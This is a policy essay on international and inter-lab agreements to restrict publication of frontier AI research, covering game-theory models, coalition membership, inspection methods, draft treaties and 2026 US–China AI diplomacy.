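*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models companies or countries choosing between open and closed AI. Opening a model gives its owner a gain, δ, from outside contributions and reputation, and gives each rival a gain, Δ, from using the model. Each player cares only about its lead over its best rival, so it opens its model if δ is larger than the resulting rise in the best rival's position.

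With two players, the first player's lead is

d₁ − d₂ + a₁(δ₁ − Δ₁₂) − a₂(δ₂ − Δ₂₁),

where d is each player's position before any release, a is 1 for open and 0 for closed, and Δ₁₂ is what the second player gains from the first player's release. The second player's choice changes the size of the lead but not which choice is better for the first. In a two-player race of this kind, assurances would change nothing, because each side has one best choice whatever the other does.

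With more players, the model predicts that when everyone is closed, those who are behind are the most likely to start releasing their work. Suppose the leader stands at 100 and a laggard at 80. If the laggard's release adds 3 points to its own position and 1 to the leader's, the gap narrows from 20 to 18. This prediction fits the pattern since 2024, in which DeepSeek and Moonshot have released weights while OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their best ones private. It also suggests that if a pact among leading laboratories failed, the most likely cause would be a release by somebody further behind.

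Mladenovic and colleagues assume that the winner takes all, that players know all the gains in advance, and that gains from different releases add up. The last assumption is the least realistic for publication restrictions, since a second paper on the same technique helps a rival much less than the first. The model also has no term for shared danger, so its players have no reason to value mutual restraint.

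*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), by the economist Li Gan, models three laboratories racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model, which includes danger, has this transition taking 18 months if the laboratories race and 69 months under a common rule. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under the rule, because none could get ahead by working faster. The numbers come from an invented scenario, and the model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also read the papers. Still, the result points to a drawback of domestic secrecy, since laboratories that hide their methods from one another keep a reason to race.

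*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a foreign rival that is six months behind and assumes it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely. These assumptions imply that 81% of the rival's progress at first comes from diffusion, meaning anything it learns from the leader. With the paper's parameters, blocking all diffusion would lengthen the catch-up time to about 20 months, and blocking half would lengthen it to about 15. A publication restriction would block only part of it, because diffusion also includes theft, hiring and distillation.

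### Who would have to join

The smallest useful agreement would cover the leading laboratories in one country. The United States already has a group of about the right size. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it has no penalties. A similar promise about publication would have to hold even when staff who want to publish leave, and the companies would need assurance that it did not break competition law.

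| Members | Who could still publish |
|---|---|
| Leading American companies | American universities, start-ups and non-profits, and everyone abroad |
| All American publishers | Mistral in France, other allied laboratories and universities, and China |
| The United States and its allies | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and Chinese universities |
| The United States, its allies and China | Laboratories in other countries, and anyone who leaks |

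Allied governments would have to coordinate their laws. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and each EU country issues its own export licences, so one reluctant government could leave researchers a legal place to publish. Coordination among allies would be politically easier than an agreement with China, but the bloc would still be restricting publication unilaterally.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) roughly estimates the delay from a complete halt to frontier AI development at each level of coordination. If only the United States halted, a Chinese company might catch up in six months. If both countries halted without enforcement elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. A publication restriction would probably cause less delay, because it hides research without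 stopping anyone's work.

One well-equipped laboratory outside an agreement to restrict publication can undo it. Even if nine laboratories out of ten withhold a technique, every rival has it once the tenth publishes. Partial participation works better for carbon emissions, because the total still falls when nine countries out of ten cut theirs.

The damage depends on how soon the outsider would find the technique. In the earlier illustration, a technique arrives through third-party publication at a rate of 1.5 a year and through other routes at the same rate. Suppose five equally capable publishers, working independently, account for all the third-party publication. If four join the pact, the expected wait rises from 4 months to 6.7. If all five join, it rises to 8 months, so four members would provide two-thirds of the full benefit.

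Leading laboratories are not independent and often reach the same result at about the same time, as DeepSeek and Moonshot did with reasoning models in January 2025. If DeepSeek had belonged to a pact to restrict publication and Moonshot had not, the pact would have delayed publication by days. A laboratory outside the pact would also gain more from each release once others stopped publishing, because developers looking for an open model or a detailed paper would have fewer alternatives.

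### What inspectors could and could not see

A member that openly breaks a publication agreement is easy to catch, because anyone can read the paper or download the weights. It may be harder to tell whether the government approved the release or one engineer leaked the file.

Other governments could not tell whether a laboratory had stopped working on a method or was continuing in secret, since it would publish nothing either way. They would also find it hard to detect a laboratory privately passing a method to its country's armed forces, or a spy stealing one. An agreement that covered only publication would permit secret research and private transfers to the military, and would leave theft to existing law.

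An agreement that suppressed more papers would also leave inspectors with less evidence. Scher points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, studies open scientific literature, and that inspectors could monitor public AI research in the same way. Barnett and Scher describe a related problem. If countries restrained each other by threatening sabotage, they would need security tight enough to keep AI away from terrorists but loose enough for governments to see each other's progress.

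Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with scientists, resident auditors and AI systems that read a laboratory's code. In one, researchers in controlled fields would submit their results to an international authority before publishing. This would stop some forbidden papers but would not detect forbidden research that nobody submitted.

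A more promising check is for inspectors to look for secret methods in use. Anyone who wanted to train a large model on monitored chips would first submit the code, and inspectors would look for unfamiliar techniques in it. A laboratory might develop a method secretly on a few chips, but it would risk discovery when it used the method at scale. The check fails if the laboratory has a large enough data centre that inspectors don't know about, and Scher considers undeclared data centres the most difficult problem.

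Small experiments are hard to detect. An earlier study that Scher cites examined the techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that developing about half of them had taken less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could concentrate on them for now. This focus becomes less useful as AI systems take over research, because copies of a model are much easier to hide than scientists are.

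Inspection can spread secrets. An American who reads Alibaba's training code to check for banned research will learn how Alibaba trains its models. An AI could review the code instead and report only whether it complied, but both sides would have to trust that the AI saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

The cost of monitoring also limits how long an agreement can last. In Gan's example of a mutual pause, both countries keep adding chips while their official models stay frozen, so a cheater needs less and less time to break out, and cooperation is worthwhile for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. A publication agreement would face a different pressure, because both sides would continue their research and build up more unpublished techniques, increasing the rewards for theft over time.

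### Treaties that restrict research

MIRI has drafted a treaty that would restrict the research itself. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also supervise clusters of more than 16 H100 chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). The treaty would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

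Scher and colleagues give three reasons for including research. First, better methods steadily weaken limits on chips. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a laboratory needs only one twenty-seventh as much after three years, and a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip to give the same protection. Second, progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Third, an entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips.

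These reasons support a ban on research more than a ban on papers. If research continued in secret, the compute needed would keep falling for whoever had the methods, and other governments would not know by how much. The treaty would also miss many small experiments, because supervision begins at sixteen chips and about half the techniques in the study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight. For experiments of that size, enforcement would depend mainly on interviews, informers and intelligence.

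The main objection to policing research is that enforcement would be intrusive. The measures Scher lists include monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detectors and sting operations, and he warns that governments could misuse them for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that without a treaty, as few as one to ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom. That argument is strong if superintelligence is near and a treaty could stop it, but someone who doubts either point has little reason to accept the surveillance.

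Deciding what to ban would be difficult too. A more efficient attention method helps a lab train a stronger model, but it also helps a hospital run an existing one. Scher does not say which research governments should forbid, and notes that the later effects of a research project are inherently hard to predict. He informally expects that a criminal ban would cut work on frontier AI to 1–10% of its previous level. The remaining researchers would probably work for a state or in hiding, and would have the strongest reasons not to publish.

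Neither government is close to signing such a treaty, and its drafters acknowledge that the political will does not exist. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise recommends that the United States and China share the locations of large data centres and updates on the abilities of their internal models. Both proposals would start by giving the other side more information, which is the opposite of what a publication restriction would do.

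### Narrower agreements

An agreement need not cover all research. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* treats openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices. Two governments could therefore agree to restrict one kind of disclosure while protecting or even requiring another.

One option is a shared list of dangerous capabilities, such as writing self-spreading malicious code or designing a virus. Laboratories would withhold weights and detailed methods specific to a capability on the list. Each side would give up little by withholding such work, and would benefit when the other kept it from criminals. But the list would probably exclude efficiency techniques, because they improve every use of AI. The agreement could therefore reduce misuse while doing almost nothing to preserve an American lead. The list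 would also need careful wording, since a precise description of a new attack could help someone carry it out.

Another option is to delay publication. Authors could register a paper at once to establish priority and publish it three months later, much as the physicists of 1939 planned. With the illustrative rates used above, the chance that a rival would still lack a technique after three months would be 69% if all the main publishers observed the delay and 47% if they did not. A delay harms scientists much less than a ban and is useful when defenders can use the time for something specific, such as patching software. For a training method, it would only postpone the rival's gain.

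Governments could also make limits reciprocal, with each side withholding papers only while the other does. Violations would be visible, and a withheld paper could still be published later. But resuming publication is a weak punishment. In the table above, if China breaks the agreement and the West responds by publishing, China's score rises from −1 to 0 because it can read Western papers again. The threat works only if China values mutual silence more than mutual openness. Otherwise, the West would need to threaten something else, such as tighter chip controls, which could turn a dispute over one paper into a trade dispute.

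Reciprocity could work better if it applied to each technique separately. A government could have the restriction on a method end automatically when anyone outside the agreement publishes an equivalent. This would spare domestic researchers from staying silent about something Chinese laboratories already use, though it would not keep the method secret. Officials would still have to decide what counts as equivalent, and an automatic deadline for that decision would help avoid delays like those in the wartime patent programme.

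### Are cyber tools common ground?

The American and Chinese governments both worry about AI that can attack computers, which contributed to the American controls on Mythos and Fable in June and to China's October draft. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts think the two countries could cooperate on their shared cybersecurity weaknesses, despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft.

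The two sides share only some of their fears. Both would benefit if criminals could not download a tool for hacking hospitals. But neither has shown that it would give up such tools for its own intelligence services, and each probably fears the other's services more than it fears criminals. An agreement could therefore restrict the public release of such tools without restricting their use by states.

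Current policies also do little to restrict the release of model weights, the most relevant route. The American testing scheme exempts open models, and China's draft would license their release automatically, so neither policy as it stands would necessarily stop a developer in either country from releasing the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos. A joint rule would have to fill this gap, which both governments could do without giving up their general support for open models. They could agree on a set of simulated attacks, test each leading model before its weights are released, and delay the release of any that scored above a certain level.

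Defenders would need an exception to any agreed restriction. A rule that kept every model with cyber skills private would have made it harder for Hugging Face to investigate the July intrusion. States would find it easier to agree to restrict tools that carry out whole attacks by themselves than to restrict models that can find a flaw or read malicious code.

This agreement would be useful, but most supporters of publication restrictions want a different one. The agreement would not cover sparse attention, quantisation or better reinforcement learning, and Chinese laboratories would keep publishing research on them.

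### What the governments and companies discussed in 2026

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). Days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up the channel, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that they also established a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

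In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the speech and adds that in September Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for coordination on safety. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

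*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, urged the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. He had earlier called higher forms of global agreement unlikely, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), and said that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

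| Initiative | What it covers | Does it limit publication? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Warnings about serious AI incidents | No |
| US–China dialogue | Testing models and keeping humans in command | No, and it may lead to more sharing |
| White House accord | Safety controls and audits at six companies | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Tools for slowing automated AI development | No |
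| Amodei's November proposals | Risk assessment, testing and the pace of training | No |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Chips, training and AI research | Yes, mainly by banning the research behind the papers |

The incident channel could still make a narrow agreement on publication easier to reach. If criminals used an open model in a serious attack, both governments would have the same case to examine and an established way to discuss it. The testing exchange could also produce the common measurements needed for a shared list of dangerous capabilities.

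A broader bargain over efficiency techniques looks much further away. China would probably want better access to chips in return for stopping its laboratories from publishing these techniques. But the September talks excluded chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), and the dispute over them was still unresolved after Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Washington would also be trading away the chip controls that publication restrictions are supposed to reinforce.
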